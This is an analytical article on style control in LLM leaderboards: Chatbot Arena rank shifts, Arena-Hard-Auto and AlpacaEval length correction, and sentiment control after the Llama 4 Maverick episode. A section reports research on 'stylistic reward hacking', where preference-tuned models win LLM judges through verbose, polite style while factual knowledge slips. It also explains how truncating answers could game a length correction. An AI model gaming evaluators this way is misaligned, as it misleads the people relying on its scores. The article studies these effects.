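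Grok-2-mini resembles the second row. Controlling for length or markdown alone dropped it to 15, and controlling for both dropped it to 18, as expected of a wordy, heavily formatted model. Gemini 1.5 Pro of May 2024 resembles the third row. It rose to 8 under length control and fell to 13 under markdown control, but with both it stayed at its original rank of 10, so an unchanged rank can result from two sizable corrections that cancel out.

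Opus's rank also depended on how the models near it moved. Markdown control lowered GPT-4o-mini to 11, Gemini 1.5 Pro of May to 13 and the April preview to 21. All three had ranked above Opus, and each ranked higher under length control. So Opus could move from 16 to 8 with a smaller gain in points than that jump suggests.

### Why Llama-3.1-405B rose but stayed sixth

LMSYS lists Llama-3.1-405B among the models that "rise substantially" in its summary, but the model is ranked 6th in its overall table both before and after controlling for length and markdown together.

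Both can be true if the summary refers to the model's score. Suppose Llama's confidence interval ends at 1265 points and five models have intervals entirely above it, the lowest starting at 1275. Llama could then gain 9 points on all five and still rank sixth. A model just below Llama could lose 9 points and drop several places if it falls into a part of the table where scores are close together.

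Llama's position changed mainly in which models shared its rank. The three small models that had been tied with it fell below it, and Gemini Advanced and the August version of GPT-4o moved up from 7 to tie with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also been tied with Llama, moved ahead, so six models ranked above Llama after the adjustment, compared with five before.

Still, the summary is imprecise. Llama's overall rank didn't rise, and its Hard Prompts rank rose one place, from 4 to 3. The ranks don't show how many points Llama gained. A later leaderboard with many more models, described below, gives a better idea of this.

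### Ranks on Hard Prompts

LMSYS also repeated the comparison in the Hard Prompts category.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (27 August, experimental) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
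| Claude 3 Opus | 14 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 11 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 5 | 12 | 8 | 13 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first here with ChatGPT-4o-latest and the experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro, though LMSYS's summary mentions only the tie with ChatGPT-4o-latest.

Controlling for style lowered GPT-4o-mini by five places overall and by seven on hard prompts, where it fell to 11th. Filtering for hard prompts without controlling for style had not lowered its rank. Controlling for only length or only markdown would have left it 7th, which suggests that its answers were both longer and more heavily formatted than those of its rivals.

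The Opus puzzle disappears in this category, since all three versions move Opus from 14 to 7. But the jump may look larger than it was, because seven models, including Opus, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo, shared rank 7 under joint control. With a tie that large, a small gain in points can move a model from the bottom of the group to its shared top rank.

On hard prompts, Grok-2-mini showed the reverse of Opus's pattern in the overall table. Length control moved it from 5th to 12th, while markdown control moved it only to 8th. In the overall table, each control had moved it to 15th. This may be because its answers to hard prompts were unusually long but less unusual in their formatting. It could also be that models around 8th and 12th had such similar scores that a small difference in score changed the rank by several places.

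### The same models in June 2025

Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025) is an automatically generated copy of Arena's text leaderboard. It lists plain scores and ranks before and after style control. The copy dates from 25 June 2025, a few weeks before Arena changed how it weights battles, so its ranks follow the 2024 rule. By then the older models had dropped to the middle of a much longer table.

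| Model | August 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 → 2 | 46 → 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 6 → 4 | 56 → 36 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 → 6 | 57 → 40 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 7 → 6 | 58 → 42 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 76 → 54 |
| Grok-2 | 2 → 5 | 43 → 44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 52 → 57 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 58 → 71 |

Every model whose rank changed in 2024 moved in the same direction again. The leaderboard has two versions of Llama-3.1-405B, which differ in numerical precision. One climbed 17 places, and the other climbed from 55 to 39. LMSYS's claim about Llama therefore looks more reasonable than the 2024 ranks alone would suggest, although the votes and opponents had changed in the meantime.

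With style control, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose two places in 2024 and 20 in 2025, but the correction to its score probably didn't grow tenfold. In the June 2025 ranking without style control, only 31 points separated rank 56 from rank 36. One unit of length changes a score by more than that under the 2024 coefficient.

### How many points the corrections were worth

A change in rank order can give a rough minimum for how far the scores moved, because one model ranks above another only if the upper end of its confidence interval is higher. If model A trails model B by 24 points in the plain ranking but ranks above it under style control, the adjustment must have shifted the difference between them by about 24 points or more. This assumes that the intervals have roughly the same widths in both fits.

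In June 2025, GPT-4o-mini had 1289 points and Claude 3 Opus had 1265, but Opus ranked three places higher once Arena controlled for style. Other reversals in Cherry AI's copy of the leaderboard imply larger shifts.

| Model that moved ahead | Plain score and ranks | Model it passed | Plain score and ranks | Minimum shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1301, 46 → 25 | xAI's second-ranked model | 1363, 15 → 28 | 62 points |
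| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with thinking) | 1317, 36 → 16 | Tencent's top model | 1376, 11 → 18 | 59 |
| Anthropic's top model | 1373, 13 → 6 | xAI's top model | 1422, 3 → 7 | 49 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1265, 76 → 54 | GPT-4o-mini | 1289, 52 → 57 | 24 |

The third row shows moves of only seven places up and four down, but these imply a shift in score twice as large as the one in the fourth row, where Opus climbed 22 places. This is because the gaps between models' scores were larger near the top of the rankings.

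The 62-point shift is large enough to lower xAI's expected win rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 59% in the plain ranking to slightly less than half under style control. If length alone were responsible, and its coefficient were still 0.249, the two models' answers would have to differ in length by 1.4 scaled units on average. With the standard deviation of 0.3 from the earlier illustration, the xAI model's answers would be about two and a half times as long as Claude's. Differences in markdown would reduce the required difference in length, as would a larger coefficient. LMArena's 2025 analysis found the coefficients fairly stable over time, so a large difference in style is a more likely explanation than a larger coefficient.

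Controlling for style tended to move a developer's models in the same direction. All ten Anthropic models on the leaderboard rose, by between 7 and 28 places, while all four xAI models and all four Amazon models fell. Amazon's top model dropped from 28th to 51st. Among OpenAI's models, only GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini fell. Developers often train a family of models on similar data and with similar feedback, so the models may well share a style. The choice between the two rankings can therefore favor a company's whole range.

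### Did the gaps grow after 2024?

Between August 2024 and June 2025, the moves stayed about the same size or grew somewhat, depending on the models counted. The average move was 2.9 places among LMSYS's 20 models and 2.8 among the top 20 models in the plain ranking of June 2025.

A fairer comparison would select the models in the same way both times. LMSYS's 20 models appear to be the top 20 after style control. In June 2025, the top 20 after style control moved by about 3.8 places on average. This figure is higher mainly because the group includes two Anthropic models that ranked outside the top 20 before style control. One rose from 26th to 12th and the other from 36th to 16th.

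These averages measure changes in rank, so crowding affects them too. But they make it unlikely that the effect was limited to the models of mid-2024. If developers had converged on a common style in that year, the corrections should have shrunk toward zero, because adjusting for a feature can't change the rankings when all answers match on it.

### The 2026 leaderboard and Arena's dataset

The *Chatbot Arena* table credited to LMSYS includes style-controlled scores from the text leaderboard of 22 October 2026. Selected entries indicate how close the leading models' scores are.

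| Rank | Model | Style-controlled score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1517.2 | 1510.6–1523.8 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1508.7 | 1501.9–1515.5 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1508.7 | 1500.6–1516.8 |
| 4 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1503.3 | 1499.1–1507.5 |
| 9 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 1495.7 | 1491.2–1500.2 |
| 18 | Kimi K3 (Max) | 1487.4 | 1482.9–1491.9 |
| 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol (xHigh) | 1485.1 | 1480.9–1489.4 |
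| 25 | Claude Opus 4.8 (High) | 1481.5 | 1477.6–1485.3 |
| 27 | GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) | 1479.9 | 1472.6–1487.3 |

Six days later another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place with 1527.5 points from 4,403 votes.

The table lists only style-controlled scores for these models, so it doesn't show which of them gained or lost most from the adjustment, or whether the gaps have grown or shrunk since 2024. The latest evidence on whether the gaps have changed is the June 2025 ranks.

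Scores are now closer together, so any correction changes ranks more. In the 2026 style-controlled ranking, 37 points separate first place from 27th, compared with 135 points in the plain ranking of June 2025. Comparing a controlled ranking with a plain one could explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it. If Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 10 points, it would fall from 9th to somewhere between 18th and 20th. At the 2024 coefficient, half a unit of length is worth about 22 points, the gap between Claude Fable 5 in 4th place and Claude Opus 4.8 in 25th. Style control could therefore move models by more ranks in 2026 than in 2024, even if the corrections in points had become smaller.

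In 2026 Arena released the history of its published leaderboards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, which lets readers measure directly how style control changed the rankings. Four of the dataset's ten arenas (text, vision, search and document) have separate subsets with and without style control. Each subset has a "latest" split with the most recent leaderboard, a "full" split with all earlier ones, and columns for the category and publication date.

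To measure the gaps, an analyst would match the two text subsets by model, category and date, and subtract each plain score from the style-controlled one. Because the scale has no natural zero, the analyst would then subtract the median difference across all models. The result is each model's gain or loss relative to the rest. The same calculation can be done for earlier dates using the full split.

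The published confidence intervals are too wide for judging how much style control changed a model's score. The scores with and without style control come from the same votes, so a lucky run of wins raises both, and most of that luck cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A 5-point change can therefore be well established even if the two intervals overlap almost entirely.

The dates of the two subsets need checking before one is subtracted from the other. If one is older, the difference mixes the effect of style with that of new votes and new opponents. In *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash was in the top ten on Arena's website but missing from the dataset. An Arena employee updated the data by hand and promised to look into the automatic process.

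Comparisons over several years also reflect changes in who votes and what they vote on. According to Arena's changelog, the battles from one-model chats, which Arena began to count in May 2026, tend to have longer and harder prompts, more coding and more detailed instructions. They also contain no ties, because Arena drops the cases where the visitor skips the vote. On any single date, the plain and controlled rankings use the same votes, so these changes do not bias one against the other. But if style matters less to someone debugging a program than to someone asking for travel tips, the style corrections could shrink over time even if no model changes how it writes.

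## Style control in Arena-Hard-Auto

Chatbot Arena needs thousands of votes to rank a model, which is too slow and expensive for a developer choosing between versions of an unreleased model. Arena-Hard-Auto estimates the result for about $20 by replacing the voters with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide which of two answers is better. Like human voters, LLM judges tend to prefer long answers, so later in 2024 the Arena team added style control to this benchmark as well.

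### From prompt to score

The team started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, longer conversations and non-English prompts. Software then sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics, and GPT-4-Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and need for technical accuracy. According to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the team dropped prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics that averaged fewer than five. It then drew two prompts from each of 250 topics. Most of the resulting 500 prompts are technical problems.

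The benchmark scores a model in five steps:

1. The model answers all 500 prompts. Its opponent is always the same baseline model, whose answers are already on file.
2. For each prompt, the judge writes its own answer and then compares the other two.
3. The judge picks one of five verdicts: A is much better, A is better, the two are about equal, B is better, or B is much better.
4. The judge compares the same two answers again in the opposite order, because LLM judges can favor whichever answer comes first. This makes 1,000 verdicts per model.
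5. A Bradley-Terry regression turns the verdicts into strengths, and the program converts each model's lead over the baseline into a win rate.

A "much better" verdict counts for more than a "better" one. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* that this weighting helps separate models.

The final score can be much higher than the average verdict. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* puts the verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1, where OpenAI's o1-mini averages 0.79 but has a published score of 92.0. Most of the difference probably arises because a win rate counts a slight preference as a win. A model that the judge slightly preferred every time would average 0.75 but win 100% of its battles.

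Version 0.1, from April 2024, uses GPT-4-0314 (the March 2023 version of GPT-4) as the baseline and GPT-4-1106-preview (a version of GPT-4-Turbo) as the judge. Version 2.0 has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts. Its baseline for the hard prompts is o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, and the Arena team's own judges are GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. The newer baseline leaves more room at the top of the scale. On Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, o3-mini has 50 points, as expected for the baseline, and DeepSeek R1 has 57.4.

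Other people run the benchmark with other judges. For example, a proposal on GitHub (2026) to add version 2.0 to another software package uses o3-mini as both baseline and judge. Scores from different judges aren't interchangeable. When the Arena team replaced GPT-4-Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge of version 0.1, Claude 3 Sonnet rose from 46.8 to 63.6 and the open model Yi-34B from 23.1 to 46.6.

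### Length-Controlled AlpacaEval

Arena-Hard-Auto's style control has a forerunner in AlpacaEval, the benchmark whose tanh scaling LMSYS rejected. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, with GPT-4-Turbo as both baseline and judge, and the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They modeled the judge's preference for model m over baseline b on instruction x as

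P(m beats b) = sigmoid(θₘ − θ_b + φₘ tanh((Lₘ − L_b) / σ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θₘ − θ_b | The difference in strength between the model and the baseline |
| φₘ tanh((Lₘ − L_b) / σ) | The effect of the difference in answer length, with a separate coefficient φₘ for each model |
| (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ | The effect of the instruction, where γₓ is its difficulty for the baseline and ψ is a model's sensitivity to that difficulty |

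Dubois and colleagues first fitted the instruction difficulties using all models together. They then held these values fixed and fitted the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so adding a model to the leaderboard does not change the other models' scores.

To predict the win rate at equal length, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions. Suppose a model is slightly weaker than the baseline, with θₘ − θ_b = −0.2 and φₘ = 0.6, and its answer is one standard deviation longer. On an instruction where the third term is zero, the length term adds 0.6 × tanh(1) = 0.46, so the log-odds are 0.26 and the predicted win rate is 56%. At equal length, the log-odds are −0.2 and the predicted win rate is 45%.

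If each model has its own length coefficient, φₘ, a developer could exploit it by cutting off the model's answers to instructions it handles badly. The model's short answers would then be the ones that lost, so the regression would attribute the losses to length and the correction would raise the model's score. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a weak penalty on large φₘ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model's strength before length.

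In a test of the correction, models were told to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Depending on the instruction, GPT-4-Turbo's plain win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The control removed most of the effect, but Claude 2.1 still gained five points over its standard answers by being verbose.

Length control also raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. (A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and equals 1 if they have the same order.) With only 38 models compared, the improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so it could be partly chance. The correlation also depends on the models and on the human ranking used. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* reports a correlation of only 0.88 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and a style-controlled human ranking of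 20 leading models on hard prompts.

### Token length and markdown density

Arena-Hard-Auto uses the same regression as the human-vote version, which models the log-odds as Xᵢβ + Zᵢγ. It has no term for prompt difficulty and uses a single length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval has one per model.

Arena-Hard-Auto's four style features are token length and the number of headers, bold text elements and list elements, each divided by the number of tokens. As in the human-vote version, the program then computes (A − B) / (A + B) for each feature and normalizes the result.

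The density separates formatting from length better than a plain count. In the team's data, answers from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B averaged 606 tokens and about 8 list elements, or 1.38 per 100 tokens. When the team told the model to explain things in detail, its answers averaged 834 tokens and about 12 list elements, but the density rose only to 1.47. The table compares these averages for the detailed and ordinary answers.

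| Feature | Ordinary | Detailed | Scaled difference before normalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 606 | 834 | 0.16 |
| List elements, counted | 8.4 | 12.3 | 0.19 |
| List elements per 100 tokens | 1.38 | 1.47 | 0.03 |

With counts, length and lists rise together. With densities, nearly all of the change appears in the length column.

The program fits β and γ together, as in the human-vote version, using the verdicts for all models. It then sets the baseline's score to 50 and calculates every other model's score as

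score = 100 × sigmoid(βₘ − β_baseline)

A controlled score of 80 therefore means the model would be expected to win 80% of its battles against GPT-4-0314 if both wrote answers of the same length and markdown density. The human-vote leaderboard reports β itself on a scale like chess ratings, while this formula compresses differences near 0 and 100. For example, a rise of 0.5 in log-odds moves a model from 50 to 62, but from 90 to only 94.

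### What changes with a single baseline

Arena-Hard-Auto compares every model only with the baseline, GPT-4-0314, whereas models in Chatbot Arena face many opponents. Without style control, the Bradley-Terry fit therefore just reproduces each model's weighted win rate against the baseline, and no model's score depends on another's.

With style control, each model's score depends on which other models are included, because all models share one set of style coefficients. If ten models are added whose long answers do especially well, the estimated length coefficient rises. The scores of other models that write more than the baseline then fall, even though the verdicts on them haven't changed.

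The single baseline also means that only variation between prompts provides evidence about style. If a model always wrote exactly twice as much as GPT-4-0314, its strength could account for the whole effect of its length, whatever the formula for the style difference. This removes a weakness of the human-vote version, where LMSYS's ratio could produce a length coefficient even if no model's length ever varied. However, relying on variation between prompts creates another problem, because every model is compared with the same 500 baseline answers.

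Suppose GPT-4-0314, the baseline, gave a two-line answer that missed the point on 20 of the prompts. Nearly every model would beat it on those prompts with a longer answer. The regression would attribute these wins to the judge's preference for length, and testing more models would repeat the error. AlpacaEval's instruction term can account for such cases because it allows the baseline to be weak on particular prompts. On Chatbot Arena, a poor short answer normally affects just one battle.

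Finally, "equal style" means matching the style of the baseline, GPT-4-0314, whose answers average 423 tokens. Answers from o1-mini average 1,399 tokens, so its controlled score predicts how it would do with answers less than a third of their usual length. If o1-mini rarely writes such short answers, the prediction depends on the assumption that the effect of length stays linear down to that length.

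### Scores with and without control

The project's code repository lists both sets of scores for version 0.1. Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto* has a copy dated 14 November. The table shows the largest changes among the leading and the weaker models, and includes several models from the previous section. The last column is the change in log-odds, calculated from the scores.

| Model | Average tokens | Plain score | Controlled score | Change | Change in log-odds |
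|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (November 2023) | 285 | 18.9 | 32.9 | +14.0 | +0.74 |
| Claude 2.0 | 295 | 24.0 | 36.6 | +12.6 | +0.60 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 354 | 37.9 | 49.7 | +11.8 | +0.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 541 | 60.4 | 65.5 | +5.1 | +0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 567 | 79.3 | 82.2 | +2.9 | +0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 691 | 85.2 | 86.4 | +1.2 | +0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 658 | 69.3 | 67.1 | −2.2 | −0.10 |
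| o1-preview | 1,193 | 90.4 | 81.7 | −8.7 | −0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 668 | 74.9 | 64.0 | −10.9 | −0.52 |
| o1-mini | 1,399 | 92.0 | 79.3 | −12.7 | −1.10 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 869 | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 | −0.83 |
| Yi-Lightning | 875 | 81.5 | 66.9 | −14.6 | −0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 821 | 78.0 | 63.3 | −14.7 | −0.72 |

Qwen2.5-72B lost the most points and GPT-3.5-Turbo gained the most. In log-odds, o1-mini moved the most, because a point near the top of the scale represents a larger difference in strength than one near the middle. Without style control, o1-mini ranked first and o1-preview second. With it, the October and June versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the first two places, and o1-mini fell to fourth.

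Markdown must account for a substantial part of some corrections. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-405B wrote answers of almost the same average length, yet GPT-4o-mini lost 0.52 in log-odds and Llama only 0.10. Both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained although they wrote longer answers than the baseline, GPT-4-0314, so they presumably used less markdown. On Chatbot Arena, the markdown coefficients were small once the regression included length. GPT-4-Turbo may therefore respond to formatting more strongly than human voters do, but the two versions of style control measure markdown differently, and confirming this would require the Arena-Hard-Auto coefficients.

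Style control also brought the benchmark closer to human votes, provided that the human ranking was style-controlled too. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* compares Arena-Hard-Auto's ranking of 20 models with Chatbot Arena's ranking on hard English prompts. Its main measure, confidence agreement, gives a pair of models 1 if both rankings confidently put them in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and 0 if Arena-Hard-Auto can't separate them.

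| Arena-Hard-Auto | Human ranking | Confidence agreement | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 98.6% | 0.967 |
| Plain | Style-controlled | 94.4% | 0.949 |
| Style-controlled | Style-controlled | 98.6% | 0.986 |

By the confidence measure, the benchmark agrees with human votes as well when neither is style-controlled as when both are. These figures show that style control changes the two rankings in similar ways, which would be unlikely if it mostly added noise, but they don't show that it makes the judge's verdicts more like human votes. All 20 models date from April 2024 or earlier, so the comparison leaves out the o1 models, whose corrections were among the largest.

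With style control, the Pearson correlation between score and average answer length across models fell from 0.36 to 0.19. Some correlation is still to be expected, since better models may also write more.

### Telling models to write more or format more

The team also tested whether changing only a model's style could raise its score. It gave Llama-3.1-70B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5-Turbo four alternative system prompts, which are standing instructions that apply to every answer. The four instructions were to give as much detail as possible, to use as much markdown as possible, to use no markdown, and to write in a chatty tone. Each cell gives the score without style control, followed by the score with it.

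| Instruction | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 → 41.7 | 78.6 → 75.5 | 23.1 → 33.2 |
| More detail | 53.5 → 39.8 | 80.0 → 71.2 | 25.6 → 28.9 |
| More markdown | 44.9 → 34.9 | 74.5 → 69.3 | 22.0 → 27.9 |
| No markdown | 37.5 → 39.9 | 61.7 → 62.5 | 18.0 → 30.4 |
| Chatty | 44.3 → 39.5 | 68.2 → 61.5 | 17.1 → 27.3 |

Asking for detail raised all three models' scores without style control, by 9 points for Llama and by less than 3 for the other two. With style control, all three scored highest with no extra instruction. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* concludes that changing length or markdown can't game the controlled scores. That is true of these four instructions, but a developer who trains a model on the judge's preferences can change its answers in many more ways.

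The adjustment also overcorrected in some cases. The markdown instruction more than doubled the density of headers and bold text in Llama's answers but barely changed their length. GPT-4-Turbo rated the markdown answers about the same as the ordinary ones, at 44.9 against 44.5 before style control. The regression still subtracted the usual advantage of heavy formatting, which put the markdown version almost 7 points behind the ordinary one.

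This may be because the benefit of markdown levels off. Llama's plain score fell by 7 points when it stopped using markdown, although its answers also became 14% shorter. Adding some formatting may help a lot and adding more may help very little, but a linear term makes the same adjustment for each increase. Another possibility is that a model normally uses headers and lists where they suit the answer, but puts them everywhere when told to use as much markdown as possible.

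If the instructions changed only length and markdown, and the adjustment were perfect, each model's controlled score would be the same in every row. Control narrowed the range of Llama's scores the most, from 16 points to 7. It narrowed GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 8.5 points to 6 and Gemini's from 18 to 14. Some of the remaining spread probably reflects real differences in the answers. Gemini's chatty answers were longer than its ordinary ones but scored 10 points lower before control, so something other than length must have lowered their scores.

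The effect of such instructions depends on the judge. In an April 2024 test by Li and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo's detailed answers raised its plain score from 23.2 to 29.9 when GPT-4-Turbo judged, and from 28.0 to 40.8 when Claude 3 Opus did. The regression therefore has to be refitted whenever the judge changes, because a style coefficient estimated from one judge's verdicts can't correct another's.

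### How judges weigh style against facts

Style control corrects for length and markdown, but judges may respond to other aspects of style and may pay too little attention to whether an answer is right. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Style Outweighs Substance*, using Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts. They rewrote the judge's instructions to make it compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness, and also give an overall verdict. They then correlated the models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores, averaging over four judges.

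| Criterion | Pearson correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The strong style correlation doesn't establish that style determined the verdicts. The same judge produced both the style scores and the overall verdicts, and it may have scored an answer higher on style because it preferred that answer overall. The correlations also compare whole models, and models that write well are often more accurate, which would explain why correctness correlates strongly too.

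An experiment in the same paper gives better evidence, because it changes one thing about the answers at a time. Feuer and colleagues altered the answers of their highest-scoring model, a version of the small Llama-3-8B, in four ways. For the "wrong" version, they changed one important fact in each answer by hand. GPT-4o-mini made the other three versions, with instructions not to change or remove any factual claims. To save money, the researchers also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

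| Alteration | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording, with no synonyms or unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact wrong in each answer | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and irritating tone | 96% |

The losses are relative to the original score, so a model with 40 points would fall to about 35 if every answer contained a factual error, to 15 if its answers were compressed, and to less than 2 if they were sarcastic.

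The comparison between sarcasm and errors is less clear than it looks from these numbers. Sarcasm affected every sentence while errors affected only one fact, and there is no common scale for measuring the severity of the two. GPT-4o-mini may also have missed many of the errors, since the prompts are difficult and it is a small model. Its verdicts can't show whether it missed an error or noticed it but didn't penalize it. Still, the 13% loss is worrying for a benchmark of hard technical questions, where one wrong fact can make an answer useless.

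Style control would address only part of this. It would restore some of the 63% that the short answers lost, because their length differs from the baseline's. It would do little about sarcasm, which can leave length and markdown unchanged. It also would not increase the penalty for factual errors, since changing one fact leaves all four style features almost the same.

Feuer and colleagues also compared Arena-Hard-Auto with SOS-Bench, a collection of 19 existing tests with known correct answers. They tracked models through preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to give answers that people or other models prefer. For the Llama-3-8B version from the previous experiment, this stage raised the Arena-Hard-Auto score from 18.0 to 40.8, slightly above the plain score of GPT-4 from June 2023. On SOS-Bench, the model's safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9 and its instruction-following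 score from 36.6 to 38.5, though the instruction-following gain was within the margin of error. Its world knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8.

So the score more than doubled while the model's knowledge declined slightly. Feuer and colleagues attribute such gains to verbose, didactic and blandly polite answers, and call this "stylistic reward hacking". The Arena-Hard-Auto scores in this comparison have no style control, which might remove some of the gain if applied. The newest of their four judges is Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. Judges that are better at finding errors, such as those of version 2.0, may penalize errors more heavily.

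## Features and leaderboards added after 2024

The four style features introduced in 2024 measure an answer's length and layout, but not its tone. This became a public problem in April 2025, when a chat-tuned version of Meta's new model reached second place on the leaderboard.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's launch announcement, which Willison quotes, said "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick scored 1417 on the Arena. Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that testers soon complained that the model did worse elsewhere than on the Arena, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed the uneven quality to early faults in how other services were running the model, and denied that Meta had trained it on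 test sets.

LMArena responded on 8 April with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. It released more than 2,000 battles for public review and promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard. It wrote that Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that LMArena was updating its policies to prevent such confusion. LMArena objected to the lack of clear disclosure rather than to the tuning. It kept the experimental version in its data, and that version ranked ninth in the July 2025 fit shown in the first section.

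The Decoder reported that the experimental version ranked 2nd without style control and 5th with it, and that the downloadable version entered at 32nd. The 32nd place was probably measured without style control, which visitors had to switch on at the time. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in a podcast interview that the released model "has no tuning for that at all, so it's further down", as Willison noted.

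A drop of three places is small beside the 30 between the two versions. In the plain ranking of June 2025, 105 points separated 3rd place from 36th, so the two versions were probably something like 100 points apart. Style control would have had to lower the experimental version much further to remove all of that. (Its controlled score was 1307, which is 110 points below the launch score, but scores from separate fits aren't directly comparable.)

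Some of the gap could have been luck, because a developer that enters many variants and publishes the best one tends to pick a variant with a fortunate run of votes. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena estimated this advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected it to vanish as new votes arrived. LMArena was defending its own testing rules, but even an advantage several times larger would leave much of the gap unexplained. It also argued that any larger gain "has to come from substantial model improvements", which is true only if anything voters prefer counts as an improvement.

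To reduce the effect of luck on scores, LMArena planned to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. In September 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" tag for models that it had tested anonymously before their release. The tag would not by itself prevent another case like Llama 4 Maverick, where the model tested on the leaderboard differed from the downloadable one, because collecting new votes for the tuned model would not expose the difference.

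The published battles suggest that style was a large part of the explanation. The experimental version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted than usual, and full of emoticons. The regression already included length and formatting, but not emoticons or the enthusiasm that usually comes with them.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* includes an example of this kind of writing. A user asks which actor owned a Doberman called Kirk, and the answer opens with "A very specific and delightful question!", uses six emojis and ends with "Happy fact-hunting!" The greeting, emojis and sign-off set the tone of the whole answer, but they add perhaps 30 tokens to more than 300 words, and no markdown, so they would barely change the four original features.

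### Sentiment control

LMArena published that post on 22 April 2025, two weeks after its statement on Maverick. The post introduced "sentiment control", which keeps the four original features and adds an emoji count and one feature for each of five tones.

Classifying tone takes more judgment than counting emojis, so LMArena used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model, to do it. The model read each conversation in full and assigned a single tone to the chatbot's side. LMArena instructed it to consider only the chatbot's wording and emotional expression, not the visitor's messages or how cheerful or gloomy the subject was.

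The table paraphrases LMArena's definitions and gives two sets of coefficients. The first comes from the regression with all ten features, and the second from one with only emojis and tone.

| Tone | Definition | All features | Emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | Extremely enthusiastic, excited or encouraging | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | Friendly, supportive, slightly cheerful | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
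| Neutral | Calm and factual, with little emotion | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | Slightly dismissive, mildly critical or frustrated | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | Strongly dismissive, angry or sarcastic | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

In the full regression, length had a coefficient of 0.238, close to its 2024 value. The coefficients for headers, lists and bold text were 0.029, 0.020 and 0.014. The emoji coefficient was −0.004, or −0.005 in the regression without length and formatting, and both values are worth less than one Arena point. LMArena had suspected that emojis might be as influential as layout, but they made almost no difference between two answers with the same tone. Emojis could still have had an indirect effect, because the classifier could see them and may have rated some answers as more enthusiastic as a result.

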